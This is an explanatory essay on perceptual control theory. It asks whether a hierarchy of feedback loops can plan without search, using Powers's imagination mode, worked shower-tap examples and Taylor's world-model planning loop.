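# Imagination mode in perceptual control theory: can a feedback hierarchy plan without search?

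## Feedback hierarchies, planning and search: the terms of the question

Perceptual control theory holds that people and animals act to keep their perceptions close to values set inside them. William T. Powers, who had worked on the idea since the 1950s, set it out in his 1973 book *Behavior: The Control of Perception*. He took its basic mechanism, the negative feedback loop, from engineering, where it is used in thermostats and cruise control. The theory arranges these loops in a hierarchy, from those that control the tension of a single muscle up to those that control a person's principles.

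A feedback loop reacts to an error that already exists. People also prepare for situations that have not arisen yet. For example, they work out how to get a sofa up the stairs before they lift it. Powers proposed that the hierarchy can do this through an "imagination connection", which returns a goal signal to the unit that sent it, as if it were a perception. Is this planning, and what does it lack compared with the search procedures of computer science? The same questions now arise for artificial intelligence, because developers train systems that pursue goals although nobody built a search procedure into them.

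### One control loop

A control unit has three parts. Its input function turns some quantity in the surroundings into a perceptual signal, p. Its comparator subtracts p from a reference signal, r, which is the unit's goal. The difference is the error signal, e, and the output function turns that into action. In the appendix to his book, Powers wrote this as three linear equations:

p = kᵢqᵢ

e = r − p

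qₒ = kₒe

Here qᵢ is the quantity the unit senses, qₒ is its action, and kᵢ and kₒ are constants. The loop closes outside the unit, because the action changes qᵢ. Other influences also change qᵢ, and control theorists group these as the disturbance, d.

Suppose action and disturbance add and kᵢ is 1, so that p = qₒ + d. Solving the equations gives e = (r − d)/(1 + kₒ). A larger kₒ shrinks the error but does not remove it. In an example from the engineering textbook *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2020), the goal value jumps by one unit. Gains of 1, 2 and 5 leave lasting errors of 0.5, 0.33 and 0.17, and at a gain of 8 the system becomes unstable.

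The usual remedy is to let the output accumulate the error over time. Such an output keeps changing as long as any error remains, so it can settle only when the error is zero. Many industrial controllers add two terms, one proportional to the present error and one to the accumulated error.

Cruise control works this way. In *Cruise control*, Murray and Åström (2019) simulated a 1,600 kg car travelling at 20 metres per second when the road starts to climb at 4 degrees. The controller receives the actual and desired speeds and sets the throttle from half the present error plus a tenth of the accumulated error. As the car slows, the error grows and the throttle opens from 0.17 to almost full. The speed falls by less than 1 metre per second, and the car is back at its set speed after 20 seconds.

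The slope enters this simulation only as a force on the car, and the controller neither senses nor forecasts it. Åström and Murray make the general point that a controller with these two terms does not use predictions of the future state. Engineers can add a third term for the error's rate of change, which amounts to extending the error a short way ahead along a straight line. To predict more than that, a controller needs a mathematical model of the process it acts on.

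Correction without prediction can look like foresight. In *When causation does not imply correlation*, Kennaway (2015) simulated a control unit whose output qₒ only accumulates error e, so that dqₒ/dt = ke. The unit senses p = qₒ + d, but not the disturbance d itself. He held the goal at zero and let the disturbance vary smoothly and randomly for 1,000 seconds. The correlation between output and disturbance was −0.999, even though the correlation between p and the disturbance was only 0.043, too small to tell from zero. The unit was removing each small error before it could grow, but an observer who recorded only the disturbance and the output might conclude that it had anticipated every change in the disturbance.

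That depends on the loop being fast. If the action takes a time λ to affect the sensed quantity, Kennaway's controller stays stable only while k is below about 1/λ, so a slow environment forces slow correction. Correcting the present error also can't handle every situation well. When Murray and Åström make the hill 6 degrees steep, the throttle reaches its limit and the accumulated error keeps growing. A driver who saw that hill coming could pick up speed beforehand or take another road. The controller can do neither because it has no representation of the road ahead. *Physical AI* (2026), a review of AI in machines that act in the physical world, describes feedback as most valuable when the model is incomplete. It adds that capable robots combine feedback with feedforward, which is action that a controller computes in advance instead of in response to an error.

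### From one loop to a hierarchy

Loops form a hierarchy when the output of one unit serves as the reference signal of another. In a cruise control that also keeps its distance, a higher unit senses the gap to the car in front and compares it with a reference of, say, 50 metres. When the gap gets too small, the higher unit lowers the reference speed of the cruise control. The speed unit below adjusts the throttle and compensates for hills and headwinds, so the higher unit doesn't have to.

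Engineers also use this arrangement. Åström and Murray describe advanced industrial systems in which high-level controllers give goal values to simple feedback controllers in a lower layer. Powers added the claim that the whole nervous system works this way. *The Construction of Reality in an AI* (2023), a review of AI research, quotes his summary of the design: "control by means of adjusting reference signals for lower-order systems".

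In *Thread on levels of perception*, a set of mailing-list posts, Powers (1992) described a perceptual hierarchy that builds upward and a control hierarchy that builds downward. Each input function combines signals from the level below into a signal for a new kind of variable, and copies of that signal go to the next level up. Error signals become reference signals for the level below, and only the lowest units move muscles. To hold a higher perception steady, the system has to keep varying the goals of the units below it.

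Powers's example of a driver who speeds up shows how much he meant to explain without prediction. The unit that controls seen speed raises the reference for felt forward acceleration, and the driver's stomach muscles tighten to keep the trunk in place against the seat. If the car is in neutral, the driver's body pitches forward. In Powers's account, this happens because a lower unit has received a new reference signal and its action has met none of the usual resistance, though one could also read the lurch as a failed prediction that the car would accelerate.

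Powers named eleven levels of perception. From the bottom up, they are intensity, sensation, configuration, transition, event, relationship, category, sequence, program, principle and system concept. He presented the list as provisional. The 1973 book listed only nine levels, and in the 1992 posts he expected all the definitions to change eventually. In the periodical Closed Loop, he suspected that eleven levels were too few but thought his co-author considered eleven too many.

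Plans belong to the ninth level, the program level. A sequence, one level down, is a fixed order of steps, like a recipe, while a program includes choice points, such as trying the shop by the station if the first one is shut. Following a program requires no invention. Powers noted in 1973 that such behaviour can appear adaptive because new inputs switch it to a different branch, although all the branches were there from the start. Reorganization, the theory's trial-and-error learning process, is what changes the network of branches.

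In the 1992 posts, Powers also pictured someone who has leaned a bicycle against a wall and must lock the door without letting the bicycle fall and spill the groceries. He wrote that this person is sorting through sequences in imagination to find one that will work. That sounds like search, and the posts do not specify a circuit that could do the sorting. They also include an estimate that no one could yet model more than the lowest two of the eleven levels. So the theory places plans in the hierarchy, but at a level whose workings Powers said he did not understand.

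### Planning, search and relaxation

Planning means settling a course of action internally before acting, in a way that then guides the action. A driver who chooses a route at home and follows it has planned the route, while one who decides at each junction by looking at the signs has not, though they may arrive just as soon. If the first driver chooses a route but absent-mindedly drives to work instead, the drive was not planned, because the chosen route did not guide it. This definition allows at least two quite different ways of settling the course.

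Explicit search means generating several candidate courses of action, evaluating each, and choosing among them based on the evaluations. *Searching for Search* (NicholasKees and janus, 2022), an essay on how to recognise search inside neural networks, gives A* and Monte Carlo tree search as examples that most people would accept. A* finds short paths using estimates of the remaining distance. Game programs use Monte Carlo tree search to explore possible continuations by sampling them. Both methods use their evaluations of candidates to decide where to look next.

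Relaxation means adjusting one candidate step by step, in the direction that reduces error, until it settles. If x describes the candidate and E(x) is its error, then x changes at a rate proportional to −dE/dx. A simple control loop does the same. In Kennaway's example e = r − qₒ − d, so the slope of the squared error with respect to the output is −2e, and the rule dqₒ/dt = ke moves the output downhill on the squared error. The cruise control reduces error by acting on a real car, while relaxation adjusts an internal stand-in for the course of action before anything moves. This makes relaxation the natural candidate for how a hierarchy of feedback loops might plan.

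A trip around a lake shows the difference. One way to choose a route is to find three on a map, measure each and take the shortest. Another is to lay a thread on the map from start to finish and shift it a little at a time, wherever that shortens it without putting it in the water. If the thread starts on the north side, it will tighten against the north shore and stop at 14 km. The route round the south shore may be only 9 km, but the thread would have to cross the lake to reach it, and every small move in that direction makes the route worse. The northern route is a local minimum: no small change improves it, although a better route exists elsewhere. Comparing three routes can also miss the best one, since all three might follow the north shore, but it will pick a southern route if one is among them.

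People disagree about whether relaxation counts as search. The most similar method on the list that NicholasKees and janus discuss is stochastic gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks. It makes many small changes to a network's numbers, each meant to reduce the network's error. They report that not everyone considers this search, and they take the disagreement as a sign that the concept of search is confusing.

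There is a fair case for counting this as search, since each position of the thread is a possible route, its length is an evaluation, and the next nudge depends on that evaluation. The process also narrows a vast number of possible routes down to one that meets a criterion, which is how NicholasKees and janus describe search at the most general level. But narrowing down cannot be enough. In their example, an image classifier reduces an enormous range of possible pictures to a single label, layer by layer, and this seems not to be the kind of process people are worried about. The process with the thread also never compares two routes, so it cannot select a northern route over a southern one that never comes up.

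Whether a system plans without search sometimes depends on whether relaxation counts as search. If a robot settles its path by relaxation before it moves, and then follows the path, people could agree on every fact about the mechanism and still disagree about whether the robot plans without search or by a weak kind of search. The wording matters in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend, because the original definition of a mesa-optimizer, a trained model that does optimization of its own, requires an internal search. Some systems also combine relaxation with explicit search. A program that relaxes ten threads from ten starting positions and keeps the shortest result is doing explicit search by anyone's standard, and it uses relaxation to improve each candidate.

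### Four questions

Because the words "planning" and "search" leave this much room, it helps to ask about the mechanism directly. The same four questions apply to a circuit diagram, a robot and a trained network:

1. Does an internal state fix a future course before the action, and does it cause the action?
2. Does that state depend on a model of what actions would do?
3. Are there several candidates, and does the system compare them?
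4. Can the system leave a course that looks good nearby but fails?

An internal state can match an action without causing it. Researchers often train a probe, a small program that reads a quantity from a network's internal signals. NicholasKees and janus warn that a probe which seems to read "king safety" from a chess network may be detecting the number of pieces on the board, and that the network may not use the quantity at all. Feedback makes correlations even less reliable as evidence of causation. In Kennaway's simulation, the correlation between output and perception was 0.002, although the perception drives the output. Researchers can get better evidence by altering the state and checking whether the action changes to match.

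Asking whether a system uses a world model helps separate planning from recall. A cook who has memorised a recipe has a course of action fixed in advance and can follow it without working out what each step will do. A world model is an internal process that predicts what perceptions an output would produce. With one, the cook could discover before starting that the pan is too small. A system without one may rehearse a course of action that is complete in every detail but physically impossible.

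Candidates can be hard to recognise. As NicholasKees and janus point out, people seldom list whole solutions and score them. They often begin with constraints. For example, almost any plan for a long journey includes booking a flight and getting to the airport, so a traveller can settle those parts before choosing the exact destination. The candidates inside a network might likewise be fragments, or objects in some internal code. Failing to find candidates therefore rules out only those in a form that the method can detect.

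Leaving a bad course is a matter of performance, and having candidate routes does not guarantee it. A random jolt could move the thread across the lake without any comparison of routes, while a system that compares a hundred routes will stay stuck if they all follow the same shore.

Cruise control serves as a baseline because the answer to all four questions is no. Only the first question takes some thought, because the controller does have a lasting internal state that causes its action, the accumulated error. But that state sums the speed's past deviations from the target and contains no future course. Åström and Murray model the car's motion with a simple equation to choose the controller's constants, but the controller doesn't use that equation to make predictions on the road.

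## Powers's imagination connection, and what it can work out

Powers's explanation of how a driver can prepare for a hill before reaching it starts with memory. Each reference signal a higher unit sends down has to specify a perception the lower unit could have, and the perceptions it has already had are an obvious source.

In *A General Feedback Theory of Human Behavior*, Powers, Clark and McFarland (1960) gave every control unit a recording function that stores copies of the unit's perceptual signal, "by some means neither we nor anyone else understands". The higher unit's output selects a recording, which is replayed as the lower unit's reference signal. On this account, someone who reaches for a light switch in the dark is trying to make the arm feel the way it felt on earlier evenings. People can still do new things, because a higher unit can replay several recordings in a combination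 that has never occurred.

### Where the signal goes

In this arrangement, the replayed recording went to the comparator, on the output side, but Powers and colleagues held that people perceive only perceptual signals, never output signals. So a person modeled this way could reproduce a past experience but not remember it. Remembering required a path from the recording to an input function.

That path can't lead back into the same unit. Powers and colleagues showed why with an input function that squares its input. If the input is 3, the perceptual signal is 9, and the unit records 9. Sending 9 through the same input function would produce 81, which is the signal for an input of 9, not 3. The next unit up can receive the recorded 9 because its input function normally receives the 9 from the lower unit. So the imagination connection runs from the lower unit's reference signal to the input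 function of the higher unit that set it.

Once the reference signal replaces the perceptual signal, the two match without any action. Powers and colleagues compared the result to dreaming or fantasy, in which "every goal set for the lower-order systems appeared to be immediately satisfied".

In his 1973 book *The Control of Perception*, Powers drew the connection as a circuit with two switches. One sends the higher unit either the live perceptual signal or the replayed recording. The other connects the recording to the lower unit's comparator or disconnects it. While the recording is disconnected, the lower unit has no goal and sends nothing towards the muscles. Powers named a mode for each of the four combinations of switch settings.

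| Mode | Does the lower unit receive its reference signal? | What does the higher unit receive? |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Yes | The live perceptual signal |
| Automatic | Yes | Nothing from this unit |
| Passive observation | No | The live perceptual signal |
| Imagination | No | The reference signal, as if perceived |

A driver who steers well while deep in conversation may have some steering units in automatic mode. A passenger watching the same road would have the corresponding units in passive observation mode. In imagination mode, the driver can sit in an armchair and imagine steering around a bend in that road.

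In a mailing-list post, *Appearance of a higher power*, Powers (1993) added that a unit cannot put itself into imagination mode. A higher unit has to switch the lower one, and the higher unit then gets back "exactly the perceptions that it specifies". He reasoned that a higher unit that did its own imagining would need an internal copy of every effect that its outputs normally have on the units below. If the switch sits in the lower unit, the imagined signal can travel up the connections that already exist for live perception.

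The drawback is that every higher unit that gets input from the switched unit now receives the imagined signal, including any that are controlling something in the real world. If a driver imagined turning the wheel with the same units that steer the car, those units would stop steering. A person imagining a mountain hike while walking to work would need spare walking units that were disconnected from the legs at that moment. Martin Taylor, a psychologist who has extended the theory, thinks the brain has plenty of spare units. He argues that over time people control far more perceptions than their muscles could handle at any one moment, so most units must be disconnected from the muscles most of the time.

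### What Powers wanted to explain

Powers and colleagues expected this one connection to account for remembering, mental planning, hallucinating and dreaming. Because an imagined signal arrives by the same route as a live one, the higher unit cannot distinguish them. That fits hallucinations and dreams, which people often take for real, but it doesn't explain how a person who daydreams about climbing the stairs usually knows the climb is imagined. Something else in the hierarchy would have to keep track of which units are in imagination mode.

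The 1960 paper also treats imagination as a matter of degree. Imagined signals seem to supply much of what a person perceives in sensory deprivation, but little in immediate danger. Powers and colleagues inferred "a kind of mixing control" that runs from full imagination to full perception. They suggested that in normal life most signals come from perception and imagination fills in small gaps, which would keep the hierarchy from trying to correct trivial errors. They couldn't say where the mixing happens.

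Taylor has proposed a wiring that would mix perception and imagination. In Powers's circuit, the lower unit sends its perceptual signal p upward. In Taylor's, it sends up its reference signal r and its error signal e. Because e = r − p, the higher unit can recover the perception as r − e. To imagine, the hierarchy only has to block the error signal, leaving r. It can also scale the error signal by a weight w, so that the higher unit works with r − w·e. Then w = 1 gives live perception, w = 0 gives imagination, and values in between give mixtures. Taylor adapted the idea from Anil Seth and Karl Friston's account of the brain, in which higher levels send predictions down and lower levels send errors up.

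The two wirings differ when a lower unit tolerates small errors. Suppose its reference signal is 10, its perceptual signal is 9.5, and it does not act on errors smaller than 1. Powers's circuit passes 9.5 upward. Taylor's passes up 10 and an error of zero, so the higher unit receives the value it specified. Taylor compares this to amateur pianists, who when alone hear the piece they meant to play, but notice every slip when their teacher is listening. The comparison fits his wiring, although the pianists may simply pay closer attention when a teacher is there.

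Direct evidence for either circuit is thin. Powers and colleagues cited brain-stimulation experiments, which at most support the idea that the brain stores recordings. They also cited a diagram of the cerebral cortex by the anatomist Lorente de Nó, in which they saw a possible imagination path, though they conceded that it had far too few connections for any complex function. Such a diagram shows that connections exist, but not what signals they carry.

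Lindsay (1974) still liked the idea. In *Behaving Man*, a review of the book in *Science*, he wrote that the discussion of memory showed "Powers at his best". He called the scheme remarkably simple for one that bore on remembering, imagination, hallucination, dreaming and learning by imitation. He was much less happy with the theory's account of learning by random change, and he doubted that even the lower levels of the hierarchy were described in enough detail to show that they would work. He wanted a mathematical analysis and a walking robot built to the blueprint.

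### Two taps and a shower

A very small hierarchy that controls a shower shows what the imagination connection can do. The hot tap is open by x turns and the cold tap by y turns, and the cold tap delivers twice as much water per turn. Two lower units control the taps, and unit A, above them, controls the flow of water. Its perceptual signal is x + 2y, and its reference signal is 10.

Unit A's error is e = 10 − x − 2y. At each step, the unit adds 0.1e to x's reference signal and 0.2e to y's. Both taps start closed. The lower units are in imagination mode, so x and y immediately take the values of their reference signals and no real tap moves.

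| Step | x | y | x + 2y | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 3 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 3.5 | 8.75 | 1.25 |
| Limit | 2 | 4 | 10 | 0 |

The error halves at each step, and the references settle at x = 2 and y = 4. This is relaxation, and in this case it is exactly gradient descent on half the squared error, E = ½(10 − x − 2y)². The slope of E is −e with respect to x and −2e with respect to y, and Unit A's steps of 0.1e and 0.2e are those slopes multiplied by −0.1.

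An imagined loop can become unstable, just as a real one can. If s replaces the 0.1 in the step size, each step multiplies the error by 1 − 5s. With s = 0.2, unit A's error reaches zero in one step. With s = 0.4, its error swings between 10 and −10 forever, and above 0.4 the swings grow.

The match with gradient descent is also exact only because unit A's outputs to the two taps are in the same proportion, 1 to 2, as the taps' effects on its perceptual signal. If unit A added 0.1e to both references, it would still reach a flow of 10, but at x = y = 3.33. Powers's theory doesn't require the proportions to match. For a unit like this one, control only requires that the outputs move the perceptual signal in the right direction and aren't too large.

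Infinitely many tap settings give a flow of 10. Unit A finds one of them, and which one depends on where the taps start. When it starts from closed taps and takes downhill steps, it reaches the nearest setting that works. If the hot tap had started 6 turns open, the same procedure would have led to x = 6.8 and y = 1.6.

More units can narrow this down. Unit B controls warmth, which for simplicity depends only on how much further open the hot tap is than the cold one. Its perceptual signal is x − y, and its reference signal is 1. At each step, it adds a tenth of its error to the reference for x and subtracts the same amount from the reference for y. With both units running in imagination mode from closed taps, the references settle at x = 4 and y = 3, the only setting that satisfies both. Neither unit has any information about the other's goal, but together they solve two equations because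 both act on the same two numbers.

On the way there, unit B's error grows from 1 to almost 2 before it shrinks, and the cold tap's reference rises to about 3.25 before it returns to 3. In a real shower, that would mean a spell of cold water, which nobody has to feel when the process is imagined. This is the main benefit of imagining in this example, because live control with fast lower units would go through the same values and end in the same place.

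Imagination can also reveal a conflict before anyone acts on it. Mansell, de Hullu and colleagues (2023), in *Living in the Loop*, define a conflict as two or more control systems with different reference values for the same perceptual variable. Their example is a person who wants to be near the edge of a balcony for the view and away from it for safety. Suppose two units of equal strength act on the hot tap, one with a reference of 4 turns and the other with 6. In imagination mode, x settles at 5, where the units have errors of −1 and 1 and their corrections cancel.

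If each unit accumulates its own contribution to the reference for x, one contribution falls by 0.1 at every step and the other rises by 0.1, while x stays at 5. With real muscles, these opposing efforts would keep growing, and Powers and colleagues warned of "violent conflict" between feedback systems whose outputs are tied together. In imagination the conflict does no harm, and the lasting errors are a sign that the two goals are incompatible.

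Some part of the hierarchy would still have to detect that sign. In Powers's hierarchy, error signals do not travel upward, so a unit above the conflict would detect it only if the conflict disturbed that unit's own perception. Taylor's wiring would pass both errors up directly. Mansell and colleagues also place the remedy at a higher level, where a change of goals can remove the conflict. For example, someone who wants to exercise outside but also stay warm can put on better clothes.

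### When a lower unit fails

Suppose the real cold tap jams at 3 turns while only unit A is running. In imagination, the references still settle at x = 2 and y = 4, and unit A's error still falls to zero. When the lower units return to control mode with these references, the hot tap reaches 2 turns, but the cold tap stops at 3, and the flow is 8.

Unit A now receives the live flow and has an error of 2. It raises both references again. The cold tap is jammed, so only the hot tap changes the flow, and the error shrinks by a tenth per step instead of halving as it did in imagination. Eventually the hot tap reaches 4 turns and the flow reaches 10. Meanwhile, the reference for the jammed tap has climbed from 4 to 8, much as the accumulated error grew in the cruise control on the 6-degree hill. If somebody then freed the cold tap, the flow would jump to 20 before unit A could bring it down.

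The short circuit can't predict any of this, because it returns each goal as if the lower unit had achieved it. Besides jammed taps, imagination mode leaves out delays, disturbances, and any effect that moving one tap has on the other. *Perceptual Control and Human Data Fusion*, Taylor's introduction to the theory for military readers, contrasts a commander who orders "Take that hill" with one who imagines what it would be like if the hill were taken. The second commander may learn that the hill would give a good view of the valley, but Powers's circuit provides no way to learn whether the troops can get up there.

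How much this matters depends on the consequences of failure. Unit A did eventually reach its goal, and a hierarchy that corrects errors quickly can work with optimistic plans. Someone adjusting a shower to a comfortable temperature loses only a few seconds if the plan is wrong, but someone planning to jump across a ravine needs to know beforehand whether they can jump that far.

A defender of Powers's circuit could reply that the hierarchy can store information about limits in further control units. For example, unit C's perceptual signal could be the amount by which y exceeds 3. Its reference signal would be zero, and it would lower the reference for y whenever y is above 3. If units A and C run together in imagination mode, they slowly settle at x = 4 and y = 3. The real taps can reach that setting, so this plan works on the first attempt.

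The reply is correct, but someone or something must have built unit C. During live control the cold tap never passes 3 turns, so unit C would never have an error and would help only in imagination. Powers and colleagues held that the hierarchy keeps a new unit when the behaviour it produces reduces errors in the body's vital variables. It is not obvious how unit C would pass that test. The other option is to put a world model in the loop, so that a goal comes back as its probable result.

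### Plans that branch

All the quantities in the shower example can change a little at a time, but plans at the program level involve choices. *Introduction to Modern Psychology* (Robertson and Powers, 1990) gives the example of a fork in chess, an attack on two pieces at once. A player sees that moving the king loses the queen and that moving the queen leads to checkmate one move later. Robertson and Powers say the player perceives all the possibilities together, to the extent that anyone can grasp them.

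The index to Powers's 1973 book lists chess and planning under imagination mode, but it's hard to see how the imagination connection could produce the perception of a fork. Suppose the player imagines moving the queen. The connection returns the perception the player specified, the queen on its new square. The player has no reference signal for the opponent's reply, so the connection can't return a perception of it. To see a checkmate coming, the player needs some process that works out what the opponent would do.

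Small corrections are also harder to define at this level. Robertson and Powers describe categories, two levels below programs, as the first perceptions that stand for either-or entities. A traveller whose train is cancelled can take the bus or a taxi, and no series of slightly better journeys leads from one to the other. Robertson and Powers do allow for some gradation. A dog either is an Airedale or isn't, but it can look more or less like one, and a breeder can act on the degree of resemblance. A choice between two vehicles might likewise rest on two signals that rise and fall until one wins. Someone would still have to specify that circuit, because the shower arithmetic doesn't.

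Lindsay noticed the same change in the book. He found "a sharp break in credibility at about level 6", just below programs, which were level 7 in the 1973 numbering. From there on, he wrote, even Powers seemed more comfortable with comparisons to computer programs than with perceptual signals and comparators. By the level of principles, Powers had stopped mentioning neural signals and comparators at all. So the best-specified part of the theory explains how a hierarchy could imagine a smoothly varying quantity, but the plans that most need explaining belong to levels with hardly any specified circuits.

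### The four questions

In the shower example, imagination sets goals for the lower units before the action begins. When the taps go back to control mode, unit A's outputs still hold the values 2 and 4, and the lower units start from those goals. If unit A had started with other values, the taps would move differently, so the internal state causes the action. The values persist because unit A's outputs accumulate. If the outputs were only proportional to its present error, the return of the live signal would erase the imagined result. The circuit also keeps no record of the order in which to turn the taps, and Powers left open what makes a person stop imagining and start acting. With those limits, the circuit meets the definition of planning, but only for plans that consist of a set of goals.

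Imagination mode uses no model of what actions would do. Unit A's input function does capture how the flow depends on the two taps, so imagination mode can work out what flow a tap setting would give if the lower units achieved it, but the function contains nothing about whether they would. Unit C shows that a hierarchy can hold a fact about the world as another control unit, but the imagination connection can't supply that fact.

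The circuit has only one candidate at any time, and compares it with a goal, never with an alternative. This remains true when units A and B run together, since both adjust the same pair of numbers. A higher unit could in principle start the process from several tap settings in turn, record where each ended and select the best. That would be explicit search, and Powers's circuit has no parts for storing and ranking the results.

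The circuit also has no way to recover from a wrong move or a local minimum. This hardly matters in the shower, because every downhill path on E ends at a flow of 10, but it can matter when the input function is curved. For example, suppose a unit has a squaring input function, a reference signal of 9, and an output that adds 0.05e to x. From x = 1 it settles at 3. From x = −4 its error is −7, so it lowers x to −4.35 and then to −4.85, and the error keeps growing, even though the nearby value x = −3 would have reduced it to zero. Outputs that always followed the slope would avoid this mistake, but they could still stop in a local minimum, like the thread on the north shore of the lake.

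## Adding a model of the world: Taylor's planning loop

Most people who imagine crossing a brook on a drinking straw will imagine the straw bending. Powers's circuit can't explain this, because it returns every goal as if a lower unit had achieved it. Martin Taylor's version puts a world model into the connection, so the higher unit receives a prediction of what the lower unit would achieve.

Taylor already suggested adding a model of the world in *Perceptual Control and Human Data Fusion*. He thought a model was especially likely at the higher levels, where an input function may work with logic rather than smoothly varying quantities. A model also lets an output have effects spread over time. Someone who imagines putting a pan of water on the stove can then imagine it boiling some minutes later, whereas a direct connection returns its signal at once.

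### Round the loop

Suppose unit A sets the goals of unit B, which normally sets the goals of units further down. During planning, the loop runs as follows:

1. Unit A compares its perceptual signal with its reference signal, and its output function turns the error into a reference signal for unit B.
2. Unit B produces an output. A switch keeps this output from the units below and sends it to the world model.
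3. The world model works out what perceptual signal unit B would have if the lower units had received that output and acted on it.
4. This predicted signal takes the place of unit B's live perceptual signal and goes up to unit A's input function.
5. Unit A has a new error, and the cycle repeats.

Taylor sees two advantages in imagined trials. They are much faster than real ones, and they leave the world unchanged. Someone who acts on a bad plan may make a good one impossible, for instance by sawing the only plank in half.

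In the shower example, unit A controls the flow x + 2y with a reference of 10, and the cold tap jams at 3 turns. Suppose the world model contains only that limit. It returns the hot tap's reference unchanged, and for the cold tap it returns the smaller of the reference and 3. Unit A adds 0.1e and 0.2e to the two references at each step, as before.

| Step | Reference for x | Reference for y | Predicted y | Predicted flow | Error |
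|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 3 | 3 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 3.5 | 3 | 7.75 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 1.975 | 3.95 | 3 | 7.975 | 2.025 |
| Limit | 4 | 8 | 3 | 10 | 0 |

The model makes no difference for the first two steps. After that, the error shrinks by a tenth per step, as it did with the real jammed tap. It takes 33 steps to fall below 0.1, compared with 7 in Powers's circuit. But the hot tap ends at 4 turns in imagination, and the real shower then gives the right flow on the first attempt.

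The cold tap's reference still rises to 8, as it did in live control. If the hierarchy sent that reference to a repaired tap, the flow would again jump to 20. If it sent the predicted values, 4 and 3, the flow would be 10 whether or not the tap still jammed. So the predicted perceptions make a better plan than the references that led to them, though it's unclear from Taylor's description of the loop which of the two the hierarchy would use.

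The model can also overestimate the flow. If the real tap now jams at 2 turns, the plan delivers a flow of only 8. Unit A then has a live error of 2, and it opens the hot tap to 6 turns. Mansell (2023), in *‘Coming Full Circle’*, argues that theories of movement should make feedback primary because it corrects inaccurate predictions. He criticises hybrid theories that reintroduce feedback only in a secondary role. Taylor's loop is compatible with that view as long as the model only helps to set goals and the system still uses live feedback to reach them.

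A model can also show that a goal is unreachable. If both taps jam at 3 turns, the flow can't exceed 9, and unit A's imagined error never falls below 1, whereas Powers's circuit would have shown complete success.

### What the model contains

Taylor distinguishes knowing how the world is from knowing how it works. Knowledge of how the world is includes things that are out of sight, such as the stairs at home. Some of this knowledge comes from what the person currently senses and the rest from memory, which goes out of date. A pencil someone saw in a drawer yesterday is probably still there, but one they saw a year ago may not be. Taylor regards exploration as preparation for planning, because people who look around without needing anything in particular pick up facts they can use later.

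Knowledge of how the world works consists largely of what Powers called contingencies, which are links the environment imposes between actions and consequences. A driver who hits a tree will damage the car, and one who speeds through town may get a fine. A contingency doesn't determine whether anyone wants the consequence. Powers thought children learn these links by pushing and pulling things, and find out how much a given force affects an object long before they learn the word "mass".

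People can also imagine worlds with different rules. Taylor's example is a walk on the dwarf planet Ceres, where gravity is so weak that rocks are easy to lift. He calls imagining "planning" only when it uses the person's model of the world they believe they live in. The same person can imagine tightrope-walking along the drinking straw while knowing that it would never work.

The model's makeup is much less clear. In *Perceptual Control and Human Data Fusion*, Taylor suggested that it might occupy parts of the control network that are not controlling anything at the time. He later left open whether it uses some of the nerve fibres in the active hierarchy or is separate from it, and used the concept without looking further into its mechanism. He finds it hard to act quickly and accurately while solving a problem, which would make sense if planning and acting shared parts, but he knows of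 no experiments on this.

Idle control units would not be enough, because they don't store how actions produce results. In live control, that step happens outside the unit. A world model has to supply the missing step, so the model is a real addition to the theory. Other researchers have made similar additions. In *PCT and Beyond*, Moore (2016) extended the theory to artificial agents that communicate, and concluded that perception in such agents is the simulation of behaviour.

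### Plans as programs

In Taylor's account, planning is control in imagination at the program level, the level of if-then choices. For example, someone arranging an outing might decide to invite Rosalind if Daphne doesn't want to come and, if Rosalind can't come either, to go with the friends who have already agreed. Each "if" describes a perception the planner can imagine, and each "then" supplies goals for lower units. The plan allows for failure because the planner has imagined that an invitation might fail.

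The plan for crossing the brook shows how a world model helps with planning. The planner imagines laying a plank across the water. A sturdy plank might wobble but wouldn't break. A very thick one might be too heavy to move, and one light enough to carry might not be strong enough. Taylor says that experience with planks usually lets him judge these things correctly. He adds that after enough crossings with the same plank, he would no longer need to imagine its weight and strength, because learning would have built them into the ordinary hierarchy.

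Moving a large rock takes more steps. The planner imagines picking it up and finds that it is too heavy. A lever would move it but might gouge the ground, so the planner imagines hiring equipment.

Taylor warns that success comes easily in imagination. When someone carries out the plan, feedback comes through the real environment, which may not work as the planner imagined. Nobody can know in advance which disturbances will occur, either. A planner can imagine several and add a branch to the plan for each, but this only helps with the ones they thought of.

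Vyv Huddy and Warren Mansell, both clinical psychologists, wrote a chapter on mental simulation in *The Interdisciplinary Handbook of Perceptual Control Theory, Volume II: Living in the Loop* (Mansell, de Hullu and colleagues, 2023). They start from Powers's account of imagination and the branching structure of programs. They treat imagining as a way for people to reorganize and regain control when they have lost it. Imagining can also do harm if the imagined solution conflicts with something else the person is controlling. For instance, someone anxious about a party might imagine staying at home and feel better, although they also want to see their friends.

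Cole, Smith and colleagues (2021) combined 123 comparisons between mental simulation and a control group, with 5,685 participants in all, and found that mental simulation had a reliable positive effect on behaviour. This is good evidence that what people imagine can affect what they do, but it doesn't show whether their imagination uses a world model.

### Grush's emulators

The philosopher Rick Grush arrived at a similar design through engineering and neuroscience. In *An introduction to the main principles of emulation* (2002), he proposed that the brain contains emulators, which receive a copy of each motor command and produce a mock version of the sensory signals the body would send back.

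During movement, an emulator can fill in for feedback that has not arrived yet. Grush cites an experiment by Wolpert, Ghahramani and Jordan in which people overestimated how far their hand had moved. The error grew for about a second, then dropped to a plateau. A model reproduces this pattern if it relies on predictions early in the movement and on feedback later.

To produce imagery, the brain blocks the commands before they reach the muscles and lets the emulator run without correction from the senses. Grush describes this with a Kalman filter, an engineering method that mixes predictions with measurements. In the simplest case, the result is:

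estimate = (1 − K) × prediction + K × measurement

When K = 1, the estimate follows the senses, and when K = 0, it comes entirely from the emulator, so the person is imagining. Taylor's wiring mixes imagination with perception as r − w·e, which can also be written as (1 − w)r + wp. This formula is very similar to Grush's, but it has the goal where Grush's has the prediction. For the jammed cold tap with a reference of 4 turns, pure imagination gives 4 in Taylor's formula, but 3 in Grush's if the emulator has learned about the jam.

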